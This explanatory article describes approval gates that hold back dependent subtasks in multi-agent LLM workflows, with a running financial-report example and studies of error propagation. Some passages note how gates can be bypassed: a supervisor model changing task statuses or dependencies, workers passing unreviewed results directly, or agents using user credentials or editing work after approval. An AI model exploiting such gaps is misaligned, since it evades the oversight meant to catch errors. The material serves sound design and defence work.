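# Requiring Reviewer Approval Before Dependent Tasks Start in LLM Agent Workflows

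## What does it mean to require approval before dependent work can start?

A large language model (LLM) is a program that produces text in response to a prompt. An LLM agent is an LLM that can use tools, such as a search function or a place to run code, and keeps acting on their results until the job looks finished. For larger jobs, developers often divide the work into subtasks and give each one to one of several agents, called workers. A central agent or a person assigns the subtasks and collects the results. LangChain, a company that makes software for building agents, uses the term "supervisor pattern" when a central agent does this for a group of specialised workers.

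The output of one subtask is often the input of another, so an early mistake can carry over into later work. As a safeguard, when a worker reports that a subtask is finished, the subtasks that depend on it can stay blocked until a reviewer accepts the result. The reviewer is often the supervisor, but it can be anyone or anything that judges results on the supervisor's behalf. In *From Skills to Talent*, Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe OneManCompany, a system that organises agents like a business. They write that its review step "prevents hallucinated [made-up] or incorrect results from unblocking dependent tasks", though this is true only to the extent that the reviewer notices such results.

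### A financial report in four subtasks

Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, built a workflow that makes a convenient example. Four agents, all running OpenAI's small model GPT-4o-mini in the basic version, produce a short report on a company:

1. The first extracts exact figures from the company's filings with the US securities regulator.
2. The second computes year-on-year changes and ratios, using only those figures.
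3. The third drafts a narrative of 300 to 500 words.
4. The fourth edits the draft and checks that it is consistent with itself.

Each agent sees only the previous agent's text. Suppose the first agent gives Boeing's cost of goods sold as $71.2 billion when the true figure is $63.1 billion. The second agent has no filing to compare it with, so it computes a change from the wrong number. The third confidently explains that change. The editing agent can confirm that the prose agrees with the ratios, but it has no source documents either.

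A dependency graph shows which subtasks need the output of which others. Here the graph is a chain, since the ratios need the figures, the draft needs the ratios, and the edit needs the draft. Other graphs branch, as in a software project described in UT Austin's lecture slides *Parallel subagents*. The documentation, a parser and the benchmarks all wait for one interface definition and can then proceed in parallel, while the integration tests wait for all of them. A dependency graph contains no loops, because two subtasks that each needed the other's output would both wait forever.

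### From blocked to accepted

A subtask in a gated workflow moves through several states. It is *blocked* while it lacks any result it needs, *ready* once it has them all, and *running* while a worker is doing it. When the worker reports that the subtask is done, it becomes *submitted*. The reviewer then marks it *accepted* or *rejected*, and a rejected subtask normally goes back for more work.

Gated and ungated workflows differ only in which of these states releases the next subtask. In the lecture slides, one line of code treats a subtask as ready when every subtask it needs is in a set named "completed". Both kinds of workflow can use that line, with different rules for who may add a subtask to the set.

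In the agent teams of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, the worker may mark its own subtask as completed. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, the manual for this experimental feature, lists three task states: pending, in progress and completed. When a worker completes a subtask, the software automatically unblocks the subtasks that depend on it. If the financial report were run this way, the ratio agent would start working with $71.2 billion as soon as the extraction agent marked its subtask as completed.

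In OneManCompany the worker can only get as far as "completed". A separate state, "accepted", requires an explicit review by a supervisor, and Yu and colleagues define readiness in terms of that second state:

ready(*v*) ⇔ state(*v*) = pending, and for every *u* that *v* needs, state(*u*) is accepted or finished

"Finished" is the final state, which follows acceptance. The ratio agent would now wait until somebody had approved the extracted figures. *Goal-Aware Dynamic Multi-Agent Collaboration for Long-Horizon Tasks* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, GAD, that has the same rule under other names. A subtask becomes ready once everything it depends on is "verified". GAD has no separate state for submitted work. The worker requests verification and, if the result fails, receives the objections and continues working.

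| State | OneManCompany | GAD | Claude Code agent teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | pending, with a needed result not yet accepted | waiting | pending, with a needed subtask not yet completed |
| Ready | pending, with all needed results accepted | ready | pending, with all needed subtasks completed |
| Running | processing | active | in progress |
| Submitted | completed | no separate state | completed |
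| Accepted | accepted, then finished | verified | no separate state |
| What releases dependents | acceptance | verification | the worker's own report |

The names of a workflow's states do not reliably show whether it has a gate. Claude Code users can attach a program that runs whenever a worker tries to mark a subtask "completed" and can block the change. The workflow then has a gate, because a subtask must pass the program's check to be marked "completed", but the state's name is the same as before. Claude Code also has an approval step that is not a gate. A worker in planning mode must send its plan to the lead agent for approval before it edits anything, but according to Anthropic's manual, Claude Code grants the approval "as soon as the request arrives, without the lead reviewing it".

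According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), an effective gate ties the review decision to a point of enforcement, so that a rejection changes what can happen next. An approval button that only records a click does not meet this standard, and neither does a supervisor prompted to review results if the scheduler releases the next subtask regardless.

### End checks, permission prompts and advice

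People use words like "review" and "approval" for several arrangements that do not hold back dependent work.

An end check is a single review of the final output. For the financial report, someone would read the edited text before it went out, but no one would review the earlier work. Agents working alone tend towards this pattern. Shen and colleagues audited 193 runs of single agents working on command-line tasks, using Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Qwen3.7-Plus. Checking made up at most 14% of what the agents wrote. It was nearly absent early in the run and peaked near the end.

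Singh and Pawar compared an end check with checks at every handoff and found that the end check came too late to help much. Their handoff checks were somewhat less strict than a true gate, which would have sent back any extraction with a wrong number. Instead, the workflow attached a correction and let the next agent start.

A permission prompt pauses an agent before a single tool call. LangChain's software can pause an agent that is about to write a file or run a database command, and a person then approves the action, edits it, rejects it or answers in the tool's place. The company's tutorial for a personal assistant uses these prompts before the agent creates a calendar event or sends an email. The person decides whether an action may run, not whether the finished subtask is right. Someone could approve every database query that the extraction agent makes and never see the figure it copied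 wrongly. A permission prompt comes close to a gate only when the action is itself the result, as with an outgoing email that the approver has read. In Claude Code's teams, workers' permission requests go to the user for approval, but their finished subtasks go through unreviewed by default.

GitHub's AI reviewer, Copilot, can give either advice, which nobody has to follow, or approval that counts towards a project's requirements, depending on its settings. On GitHub, where programmers store and share code, a pull request is a proposed set of changes that others can review before it enters the main version. By default, Copilot only leaves a comment on a pull request, which does not count as an approval. According to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026), each review now also includes an assessment of whether the change is ready, which does not count either. Administrators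 can, however, let Copilot approve changes to all files or chosen ones, and its approval then counts towards the project's requirement. New changes cancel Copilot's approval, just as they cancel a person's. An approval requirement needs some rule like this, because a worker could otherwise get one version approved and pass on another.

### Who reviews

The reviewer can be a person. Tang, Zhou and Chen (2026), in *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows*, describe a template in which a model improves a submitted text and the workflow then asks someone for approval over Slack or email. The workflow publishes the text if the person approves it and follows a separate branch if they reject it. If nobody answers in time, the request goes to a manager. Without a rule for this case, which is easy to forget when designing a gate, the work would get stuck.

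The reviewer can also be another model, or another copy of the same one. In OneManCompany, the reviewer is typically the agent that owns the parent task. GAD starts a verifier with a fresh context, and the verifier must address every acceptance condition and cite evidence for each. In the GAD experiments, the verifier ran on the same base model as the worker, so the two may well have missed the same kinds of errors.

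The third kind of reviewer is a program. The checks that Singh and Pawar placed at handoffs compare numbers with reference values, allow a 2% difference for rounding, and don't call a model. In *Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Xu, Mitra and colleagues, 2025), a planning model writes the checks in advance, some as Python code and some as plain-language instructions for a verifier model. A subtask fails if any of its checks fails.

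The mix of program checks and model checks depends heavily on the work. With GPT-4.1 as the usual planner, tasks from the programming benchmark HumanEval averaged 8.71 program checks and 1.75 model checks. For questions that required combining information from several news articles, the averages were 0.25 and 7.36. Checks on the financial report would probably also divide by type of work. A program can compare an extracted figure with the filing, but it is hard to write one that can tell whether a paragraph about supply chains follows from a table of ratios.

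Many workflows combine different kinds of reviewers. GAD runs its executable checks first and calls the model only if they pass. In an invoice workflow that Tang and colleagues examined, programmed steps repair badly formatted output and look for duplicates, and only ambiguous cases go to a person. None of the programmed steps fully checks the extracted amounts against the original invoice, so a wrong amount that looks ordinary could pass them all.

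### Two ways for a review to go wrong

"Accepted" means that a reviewer approved the result, not that the result is correct. A false acceptance happens when the reviewer approves a wrong result. If the reviewer approves the $71.2 billion figure, the ratio agent starts work on it just as it would have without a gate. A false rejection happens when the reviewer turns down a correct result. The extraction agent then has to redo a figure that was right, and all downstream tasks wait. A reviewer who accepts everything adds delay without stopping any errors. Rejecting everything stops all errors, but it also prevents any dependent work from starting.

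Published figures for these errors need careful reading because papers use "false positive" for opposite errors. Singh and Pawar use it for a correct value that the check rejects, while Xu and colleagues use it for a failed result that the check passes. Singh and Pawar report a false positive rate of 0.4%, or 1 in 266, but the 266 are the occasions on which their check intervened. The rate is therefore the share of interventions that were mistaken, and it does not measure how many wrong numbers the check let through.

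### How common such gates are

The best available count covers only human approval on one platform. Tang and colleagues collected 6,003 public workflows from n8n, a service where users connect apps and models by arranging blocks in a diagram. They followed the connections from each LLM step up to six steps downstream, looking for an external action such as sending a message or updating a database.

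In 167 workflows (2.78%), at least one path from a model to an action passed through a human decision. Another 2,509 (41.80%) had no human decision on any path, but at least one path passed through a programmed step. In 1,592 (26.52%), the model's output could reach an action without passing through either. The remaining workflows had no traceable path. Excluding them raises the share with a human decision to only 3.9%.

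Tang and colleagues included any branching, parsing or validation step in the middle group, so it is not a count of program gates. A block that sorts emails into folders counts the same as one that stops bad output. The human figure could be too low or too high. The detector looked for explicit signs such as "wait for approval" and ignored vaguer words like "review", so it may have missed some real approvals. But a single human-approved path was enough for a whole workflow to count as human-gated, even if other paths had no approval. A manual check of 200 workflows supported the detector's reading of the diagrams.

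Public templates also lean towards tutorials and demonstrations, and companies with more at stake may well require approval more often in their private workflows. The larger limitation here is that the study counted only approvals before external actions. It would not have counted a reviewer's approval of the extracted figures before the ratios were calculated if no email or database update followed.

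## How do wrong results spread when nothing stops them?

Suppose a job has five subtasks in a row and each worker gets its subtask right 80% of the time. If the errors are independent, all five come out right with probability 0.8⁵, or about 33%. In general, *n* subtasks with success rate *p* all succeed with probability *pⁿ*. With a 95% success rate per subtask, the chance that all succeed is 77% for five subtasks and 60% for ten. For all five to succeed 90% of the time, each would need a success rate of about 98%.

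### Where the multiplication goes wrong

Errors are often not independent, since workers that run on the same model may well fail on the same jobs. If all five workers failed on exactly the same jobs, the chain would succeed 80% of the time rather than 33%. Wrong inputs have the opposite effect, because they lower the next worker's chances of success. In the financial report, the ratio agent can do its arithmetic correctly and still produce a wrong ratio if the cost figure it receives is wrong.

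The calculation also leaves out repair. It gives the chance that every subtask comes out right, but the final result can be right even if an earlier one was wrong. Suppose a worker with a correct input succeeds 80% of the time, and a worker with a wrong input still produces a correct output with probability *r*. If *q* is the chance that one result is correct, the chance for the next is

0.8*q* + *r*(1 − *q*)

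With no repair (*r* = 0), the fifth result is correct 33% of the time, as before. This rises to 45% with *r* = 10% and 61% with *r* = 30%. Because even modest repair raises the figure this much, 33% is a poor forecast for any workflow whose repair rate nobody has measured.

Later agents can also introduce errors. *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) separates three outcomes: an earlier error passes through, a later agent corrects it, or a later agent overrides a correct answer. Scoring only the final answer doesn't show which of these happened.

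Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, tried to use the behaviour of individual agents to predict how errors spread. They ran six kinds of workflow on three Qwen models, with and without planted errors, to estimate how strongly each agent passed a disturbance on, and then combined these estimates along the workflow's connections. The predicted size of the effect on the final output had a rank correlation of 0.84 with the measured size, compared with 0.47 for a direct regression. How far an error spreads therefore depends a good deal on which agents it passes through and how they are connected, and a single success rate does not measure either of these.

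### One wrong cost figure, followed to the end

Singh and Pawar measured what happens to wrong numbers in their four-agent financial workflow when no one checks the handoffs. They started with FinanceBench, a set of 150 questions about company filings, with expert-annotated answers. They dropped ten that gave them no numbers to alter and used GPT-4o-mini to rewrite the other 140 as longer, multi-part requests.

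As soon as the first agent had extracted its figures, a program changed two or three of them per question, 346 in all. It moved dollar amounts and other large numbers up or down by 15 to 40%, and percentages by 3 to 12 percentage points. The other three agents, all running GPT-4o-mini, then worked from the altered text. (The Boeing figure of $71.2 billion is 12.8% too high, just outside this range, so it is best treated as an illustration.)

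Singh and Pawar ran two detectors on each agent's output. One was GPT-4o, acting as a forensic auditor, which flagged whatever looked suspicious without seeing the source documents. The other was a program that compared numbers with the reference answers, the supporting evidence and the first agent's unaltered output, allowing a 1% difference. An ordinary reviewer would not have that unaltered output, so the program's results are closer to an upper limit on what a reviewer could detect.

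| Output checked | GPT-4o judge | Comparison program | At least one of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracted figures | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| Ratios | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
| Draft | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
| Edited report | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

In the edited report, 82 of the 346 errors (23.7%) escaped both detectors, though at least one detector had caught nearly all of them earlier. For 37 errors, the only detection came right after extraction, and another 31 were last detectable in the ratios. The judge's detection rate fell most between the figures and the ratios, by 11.6 percentage points, then by 7.2 between the ratios and the draft and by 2.3 during editing.

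The Boeing example helps explain this pattern. Anyone with the filing can look up the extracted figure of "$71.2 billion", but a judge without the filing can only assess whether it is plausible, which it is for a company of Boeing's size.

The second agent turns the figure into an 8.3% year-on-year increase. Checking that percentage requires the costs for both years and a repeat of the calculation. A reader can't recover the costs from the percentage alone, because many pairs of costs give the same result. Costs may also have fallen, because overstating this year's costs by 12.8% makes any real fall of less than about 11% look like a rise.

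The third agent attributes the increase to supply chain disruptions. This explanation makes the increase more believable to the reader, and it contains no number that a program could compare with the filing. The editing agent checks for consistency and finds nothing wrong because the ratio and the explanation are both based on the same figure.

The comparison program still caught two thirds of the errors in the edited report. In the Boeing example, the finished sentence still contains "$71.2B", so a reviewer with the filing could catch the error. Editing makes errors harder to catch, especially for a reviewer who has only the text.

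An error counted as "undetected" may no longer be in the final output. In the no-checks arm of Singh and Pawar's later gate experiment, where Gemini 2.5 Flash ran the workflow, the altered values appeared in the first output 96.8% of the time but in the last only 60.7%, because later agents had left many of them out. Some of the 82 escapes may be similar omissions, which are harmless unless a ratio based on the missing figure remains. The two experiments used different models, so a rate from one can't be subtracted from a rate from the other.

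Singh and Pawar write that every planted error was detectable at the first stage, but they report a detection rate of 97.7% there. Their records of individual errors show only that at least one of the two detectors caught each error at one or more of the four stages. They also don't report how often the judge flagged correct figures in this experiment, and a judge that flagged everything would score well on detection. The planted errors were fairly large, and Singh and Pawar did not test changes below 5%, which would probably be harder for a judge to notice from the start.

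### When later agents repair errors

In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) got a more encouraging result from chains of two and three agents. They ran 250 chains of each length on ten subjects, including photosynthesis, the Roman Empire and blockchain, with GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3 70B. They split each response into individual claims and scored how poorly the reference facts supported each one, using text similarity and a model's judgement. The average of these scores runs from 0 to 1, but it is not the share of claims that are false.

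In the three-agent chains this score fell from 0.422 after the first agent to 0.272 after the last. Factual accuracy, which they scored separately, slipped from 0.789 to 0.769. The histories of individual claims help to explain how both could fall:

| What happened to a claim at the next agent | Share of classified cases |
|---|---|
| Corrected | 35.2% |
| Kept its error | 21.3% |
| Error weakened | 19.4% |
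| Deleted | 11.4% |
| Error amplified | 7.3% |
| Correct claim spoiled or needlessly removed | 3.8% |
| Changed into a different claim | 1.6% |

Correction was much more common than amplification. But deleting a doubtful claim also improves the score, and a dependent task may need a fact that an agent deleted.

The order of the models explains part of the improvement. Jamshidi and colleagues report the same averages for each model as for each position, which implies that GPT-5.3 always went first in the main experiment, DeepSeek-V3 second and Llama 3 70B third. The score could have fallen simply because Llama does better on this measure. A separate test with all six orders suggests that position also matters. GPT-5.3 averaged 0.418 when it went first but 0.326 or 0.338 when it went last, so a bit more than half of the original drop remains when the model stays the same.

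Errors faded here but survived in the financial workflow, perhaps partly because the scores measure different things. The agents also had very different information, and an agent can correct an inherited error only if it has another way to find the right answer. Each agent in Jamshidi and colleagues' chains saw the original question and every earlier response, and the questions were about general knowledge that a model may well have learned in training. Singh and Pawar's later agents saw only the previous agent's text, and a model is unlikely to remember a particular line of a particular filing.

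Comparisons with single agents fit this explanation. A single agent had a factual accuracy of 0.792, higher than that of the three-agent chain. A single agent with retrieved documents reached 0.798 or 0.815 (Jamshidi and colleagues give both figures). On this measure, access to evidence helped more than two further rounds of rewriting.

### What "17 times" counts

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports that independent agents amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, compared with 4.4 for centrally coordinated agents. The study tested 260 combinations of model, benchmark and team structure. The models ranged from GPT-5 nano and Gemini 2.0 Flash to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the six benchmarks covered financial analysis, web research, office work, planning in Minecraft, software repair and command-line tasks.

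In the independent design, three agents work separately and a final step joins their outputs without comparing them. In the centralised design, a supervisor divides the work among three workers, then checks and combines their outputs, over at most five rounds. Other teams debate as equals or mix the two approaches. All have the same token budget (tokens are the pieces of text a model reads and writes).

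Kim and colleagues define two amplification factors. The task-level factor is the team's failure rate divided by the failure rate of a single agent. The trace-level factor, which gives the 17.2 and the 4.4, estimates from the tokens in the run's log how much extra work coordination failures caused. In the table, the task-level factors follow from the average success rates:

| Structure | Tasks solved | Tasks failed | Task-level factor | Trace-level factor |
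|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 53.4% | 1 | 1.0 |
| Independent agents | 37.0% | 63.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 |
| Central supervisor | 46.3% | 53.7% | 1.01 | 4.4 |
| Debate among equals | 47.7% | 52.3% | 0.98 | 7.8 |
| Supervisor plus debate | 45.2% | 54.8% | 1.03 | 5.1 |

The independent teams failed tasks about 1.2 times as often as a single agent. They could not have failed 17.2 times as often, since 17.2 times the single agent's 53.4% failure rate is more than 900%. Kim and colleagues put the task-level factors at roughly 1.1 to 1.3, slightly above what most of their averages imply. But they explain the 17.2 by saying that "individual mistakes cascade to the final output", which encourages readers to take it to mean that agents without a reviewer make 17 times as many mistakes.

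The trace-level factor is also a poor predictor of which teams succeed. Debating teams had a higher factor than centrally coordinated ones and solved slightly more tasks. In a regression that included the other measures of coordination, the factor had no significant relationship with performance (*p* = 0.658). It's unclear what the factor measures for independent agents, which have the highest value even though Kim and colleagues record no coordination failures for them.

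The paper's section on error dynamics also reports a third measure, the rate of factual errors, which is more relevant to gates. Teams whose agents could check one another made 22.7% fewer factual errors than a single agent on average, while independent teams made 4.6% more. A central supervisor helped most with forgotten context, reducing these omissions to 8.3%, compared with 15.8–25.2% for single agents. It reduced accumulated numerical errors less, to 18.3% from 20.9–24.1%. This smaller improvement is discouraging because wrong numbers are the errors that spread through the financial report.

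These results don't measure the effect of a gate. The supervisor in this study assigns work, passes information around, checks results and writes the combined answer. No team had a supervisor that did everything except the checking, so the results don't show how much the checking contributed. The supervisor checks results before combining them, but Kim and colleagues describe no rule that blocks a subtask until the result it needs has been accepted. A supervisor that looks at one round's results before starting the next may sometimes have a similar effect, depending on what it does next.

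Central coordination also did badly on tasks whose steps had to happen in order. On the Minecraft benchmark, single agents succeeded 56.8% of the time, centrally coordinated teams 28.2% and independent teams 17.0%. In the logs, teams created unnecessary subtasks, such as having a separate agent look up a recipe that was available instantly. On financial analysis, where agents could study different aspects of a company in parallel, centrally coordinated teams reached 63.1%, against 34.9% for single agents. Whether the task divided naturally seems to have mattered far more than whether anyone checked the work.

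### How often poor checking is to blame

Experiments with planted errors show how a mistake spreads. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) examined what goes wrong when no errors are planted, using 1,642 logs from seven multi-agent frameworks running models from 2025 or earlier. The systems failed on 41% to 86.7% of their tasks. The paper identified 14 kinds of failure from the logs and sorted them into three groups.

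Problems of system design, such as ignoring the task's instructions, made up 44.2% of the failures they recorded. Misalignment between agents, for example when one fails to ask another for clarification, made up 32.3%. The remaining 23.5% were failures of verification. The breakdown of that last group, which also appears in *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), is as follows:

- In 6.2% of cases the system stopped before the task was complete.
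- In 8.2% there was no check, or only an incomplete one.
- In 9.1% there was a check, and it approved something wrong.

Gates could prevent more or less than 23.5% of failures. A required review would deal directly with missing checks, but wrong approvals, which were slightly more common than missing or incomplete checks, happened although a check was in place. A good reviewer could also catch many failures from the other two groups. For example, Cemri and colleagues count a worker ignoring its instructions as a design problem, but a reviewer who compares the result with the instructions may still stop that result from reaching the next worker.

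Verification can fail even when no statement is false. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a chain of agents that produced a confident probability for a forecasting question, although the later agents had never checked whether the earlier agents' evidence had any substance. A program that compares numbers with a source would find nothing to reject here, so the reviewer would have to judge whether the evidence was strong enough for the next agent to build on.

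A wrong approval does not always ruin the final result either. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* applies the same taxonomy to agents that carry out investigations. With Gemini 3 Flash, wrong approvals occurred in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones. The figures were 83% and 43% for Kimi K2, and 94% and 50% for GPT-OSS-120B. Part of each gap is to be expected, since a run that ends in a wrong answer will often include a check that let it through. The successful runs are more informative. In up to half of them, an agent approved something wrong, but a later step repaired the error or nothing important depended on it.

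## How does a workflow hold back dependent tasks until approval?

A review can stop an error from spreading only if the scheduler, the program that starts the agents, waits for the reviewer's decision. The usual definition of an agent workflow requires only that the earlier task be finished. In *Multi-Objective Scheduling of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Workflows in Cloud Computing* (2026), for example, an agent "must complete" before another agent that needs its output can start. A gated scheduler starts the second agent only after a reviewer accepts that output.

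### The scheduling loop

In the pseudocode below, a subtask is idle when no worker is doing it and no reviewer has it.

```
accepted = {}        # subtask -> the approved version of its output

repeat until every subtask is in accepted:

    for each idle subtask t that is not in accepted:
        if accepted contains everything t needs:
            start a worker on t with those accepted versions

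    when a worker submits version v of t:
        send v, the criteria for t and the evidence to the reviewer

    when the reviewer gives a verdict on v:
        if the verdict is "accept" and v is still the current version:
            accepted[t] = v
        else:
            make t idle again and attach the reviewer's objections
```

A worker can submit a result but cannot add it to `accepted`, so submission alone does not release dependent tasks. A real scheduler also needs a limit on attempts, because a subtask that never passes review would keep this loop running forever.

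pydantask's *Supervisor Workflows & DAG Modes*, a manual page for a Python library that runs teams of agents, describes nearly the same loop. A finished result waits in a state called "needs review" until a critic model passes or fails it. The supervisor, also a model, chooses what to run next, but ordinary code skips any choice whose inputs have not all passed. A supervisor that picked the ratio agent too early would therefore have no effect.

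The supervisor in pydantask may still be able to bypass the approval gate in two ways. It has a tool for changing a subtask's status, and the manual mentions no limit on which status it can set. It can also rewrite dependencies in two of the three planning modes, but not in the third, which is for fixed plans. If it removed the ratio task's dependency on the extracted figures, the ratio agent could start without any figures.

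In *From Agent Loops to Structured Graphs*, Wei (2026) proposes keeping the task graph fixed while a plan runs and creating a new version of the plan for any change to its structure. In 42 of the 70 open-source agent projects Wei surveyed, a single model decided each next step by reading a growing record of the work. The dependencies existed only in that text, so no code could stop the model from taking steps out of order. Wei has not yet built or tested the proposed design.

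### Five subtasks with a branch and a merge

Suppose the financial report also needs charts. Two subtasks, the ratios and the charts, now depend on the extracted figures. The draft depends on both, and the edit depends on the draft.

| What has just happened | Figures | Ratios | Charts | Draft | Edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The run begins | running | blocked | blocked | blocked | blocked |
| The worker submits $71.2 billion | submitted | blocked | blocked | blocked | blocked |
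| The reviewer rejects it | running | blocked | blocked | blocked | blocked |
| The reviewer accepts $63.1 billion | accepted | running | running | blocked | blocked |
| The reviewer accepts the ratios and starts on the charts | accepted | accepted | submitted | blocked | blocked |
| The reviewer rejects the charts | accepted | accepted | running | blocked | blocked |
| The reviewer accepts the new charts | accepted | accepted | accepted | running | blocked |
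| The reviewer accepts the draft | accepted | accepted | accepted | accepted | running |

Rejecting the figures delays the whole report, since everything else depends on them. If the reviewer rejects only the charts, the accepted ratios stay accepted, and only the draft and the edit have to wait. Without a gate, the ratio and chart agents would both have started in the second row, using the wrong figure.

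A merge can go wrong even when every input has passed its own review. *Beyond Object Validation* (Liu, 2026) describes a research pipeline that passed every individual check, yet a 100-point "Gold Path" appeared in its report when its records supported a score of 60 points and a failed certificate. In the financial report, the ratios might cover one fiscal year and the charts another, with no error in either. Someone has to compare the two before the draft starts, and the simplest way to arrange this is to make the comparison its own subtask.

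Liu recommends that the checking program recompute the main conclusions from the original records, without the code the generator uses to judge its own work. In the failed pipeline, the two programs shared code and assumptions, so the same mistake could appear in both. Liu has not yet tested whether the full scheme catches more errors than existing checks.

### What a reviewer needs

The reviewer needs acceptance criteria written before the work begins. Without them, the reviewer can easily accept a result just because it looks plausible. For the extracted figures, the criteria might be that every number matches the filing and is labeled with its fiscal year.

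*Loop Engineering* (Pang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how agents build and release software at MewDesign, which sells an AI design product. One agent writes a plan, and a person must approve an exact version of it before another agent writes any code. Each later step has a list of claims that need evidence before the work can move on.

The evidence has to support the specific claim being made. A MewDesign server once accepted a request to install new software before the running software had changed. Its reply proved only that the request had arrived, so the workflow now also checks which version is running and whether it works. Similarly, an extraction agent's statement that it checked its figures is weak evidence that they are right, so the reviewer needs to see the relevant page of the filing.

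Some tools don't show the reviewer the source of an agent's output by default. In AgentEnsemble, a framework that runs agents in sequence, the reviewer sees the task description and the agent's output, according to *Human-in-the-Loop Review* in its manual. A person reviewing Boeing's costs this way would see "$71.2 billion" with no filing beside it, unless the developer had told the agent to include the source.

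Finally, the verdict has to name the exact version that the reviewer saw. Software usually identifies a version by its hash, a short code calculated from the content, which changes whenever the content does. At MewDesign, an approval records who gave it, for which action and target, for which version, within what scope, at what time, and whether anyone has already used it. Pang and colleagues define a valid approval roughly as follows:

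valid ⇔ trusted approver ∧ right target ∧ approved version = current version ∧ action within scope ∧ not yet used ∧ not out of date

If a worker changes even one line, the code no longer matches the approved version and the approval lapses. In one case traced in detail, new code arrived after approval, so the workflow discarded the approval and did not rely on the old test results. Of five code changes approved for a test release, three went ahead, and the workflow stopped the other two before merging them.

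This evidence comes from a handful of cases at one company, with no comparison group, so it shows that the mechanism can work but not how reliably. A small gap also remains because the code can change after the software checks the version but before it acts.

### The four conditions of Guarded Commits

Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues (2026), in *Guarded Commits*, set out what software should check immediately before an irreversible action, such as merging code or publishing a translation. Their design keeps approvals in a ledger, a record that programs can add to but not alter. A small program called the commit adapter holds the password or key for the action, which the agent never receives. The adapter acts only if four conditions hold:

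1. *Every path has a gate.* The plan states what kind of approval each route to the action requires, and the adapter compares this with the route that the workflow actually took. The workflow software records the route, because a model could misreport it. This prevents a change to security settings from reaching the merge through a branch that someone built for documentation and left without a security review.
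2. *The policy is pinned.* When the process starts, the software fixes the version of the approval rules and the part of the ledger that count. The approval must come from the same version. This prevents an approval given under an old rule, when one reviewer was enough, from authorising an action that now needs a specialist. It also means that a stricter rule adopted midway does not apply until the next process starts.
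3. *The artifact is identical.* The hash of whatever the adapter is about to merge or publish must match the hash in the approval. This prevents an agent from adding a line to the code after the reviewer has approved it. If the reviewer makes an edit, the record holds the original, the edit and the result, and the adapter uses the result.
4. *Reuse is safe.* An earlier decision can count again only if the policy and the relevant context are the same and the reviewer's authority is still valid. The software must also write a new record that leads back to the original decision. For code, the context includes the test results, so an approval given when the tests passed cannot carry over to the same code once they fail. Automated approvals must pass the checks that their own rule specifies.

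If any condition fails, the adapter blocks the action. The workflow then goes back to checking the plan or gets a new decision, often from a person.

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested the path check on 999 artificial plans, some of which had a missing gate, the wrong kind of gate or a gate that covered only some routes. The check made no mistakes. They also reconstructed 252,386 stored items from public records of code review, translation and writing assistance, and every hash matched. These tests support the path algorithm and the record-keeping, but they don't show that a deployed adapter would stop an agent that tried to bypass it.

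The protection works only if the adapter alone holds the key. According to Bindschaedler and colleagues, Claude Code and the code editor Cursor typically run commands with access to the user's own credentials, so an agent in either tool could act without the adapter. The four conditions also don't test whether the reviewer was right, so an approved figure of $71.2 billion would pass all of them even if it was wrong.

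### What carries over to internal handoffs

The design protects actions that nobody can cleanly undo. A handoff between two agents is usually easier to reverse, because the supervisor can discard the ratios and start again. Keeping a full ledger for every handoff would probably be excessive, but each condition has a simpler counterpart inside a workflow.

To cover every path, the dependency graph must include everything a worker reads. In Claude Code's agent teams, for example, workers can message each other directly, so an extraction agent could send its unreviewed figure to another worker while the task list still shows the ratio calculation as blocked. A worker could also read the unreviewed figure from a shared folder.

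Pinning the policy means recording which criteria the reviewer applied. If the team later tightens the rounding tolerance, the supervisor can see which results met only the old tolerance.

The identical-artifact condition applies here almost unchanged. The scheduler should give dependent tasks a copy of the accepted version, not a link to a file the worker can still edit. It should also record which inputs each result used, because if somebody corrects the figures after the reviewer has accepted the ratios, the ratio file will be out of date but its hash will stay the same.

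A result can keep its earlier acceptance if the result, its inputs and its criteria are all unchanged. This matters mostly when a workflow restarts. Only the scheduler should be able to mark a subtask as accepted, and only after a reviewer approves it, just as only the adapter should hold the key to an external action.

### Gates in existing systems

*UCAgent* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that tests chip designs by simulating them and comparing their behaviour with the specification. The agent works through up to 31 stages, some off by default, each with its own checker. The model can call a tool named Check to test its work and another named Complete to request the next stage, which starts only if the checker passes the output. Otherwise the model receives specific error messages and tries again. Developers can also add checkers that pause the work until an engineer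 has looked at it.

Many of the checks compare labels. The model first labels every behaviour in the specification that needs testing, then must reuse those labels in its test plan and tests. A label that appears only in the test plan suggests that the model invented a requirement, and a label missing from the plan suggests that it omitted one. In an example from Wang and colleagues, Qwen3-Coder-Plus renamed "overrun" as "overflow" and added an "underrun" case that did not belong in the design.

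The label checks depend on the first list being correct. At that stage, the checker looks at the format of the labels and whether there are a reasonable number of them. If the model invents the label "underrun" there and formats it correctly, the later checkers will treat it as valid and require tests for it.

With Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Qwen3-Coder-Plus, the agent finished testing four chip modules in 40 to 180 minutes each. Claude failed checks 67 times while writing tests for one module before passing. The workflow's stages are small because Wang and colleagues kept splitting those where such failures caused the most trouble. They did not run the same models without the checkers, so the results don't show how much the gates contributed.

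AgentEnsemble has a more general gate that pauses the run and asks a person for a decision. After a task, the reviewer can pass the output on, replace it with corrected text or stop the run. The manual lists no option to send the work back to the agent, so a reviewer who spots the wrong cost figure must fix it themselves or end the run. Developers can require approval from someone with a particular role, such as a manager, and make the gate wait indefinitely.

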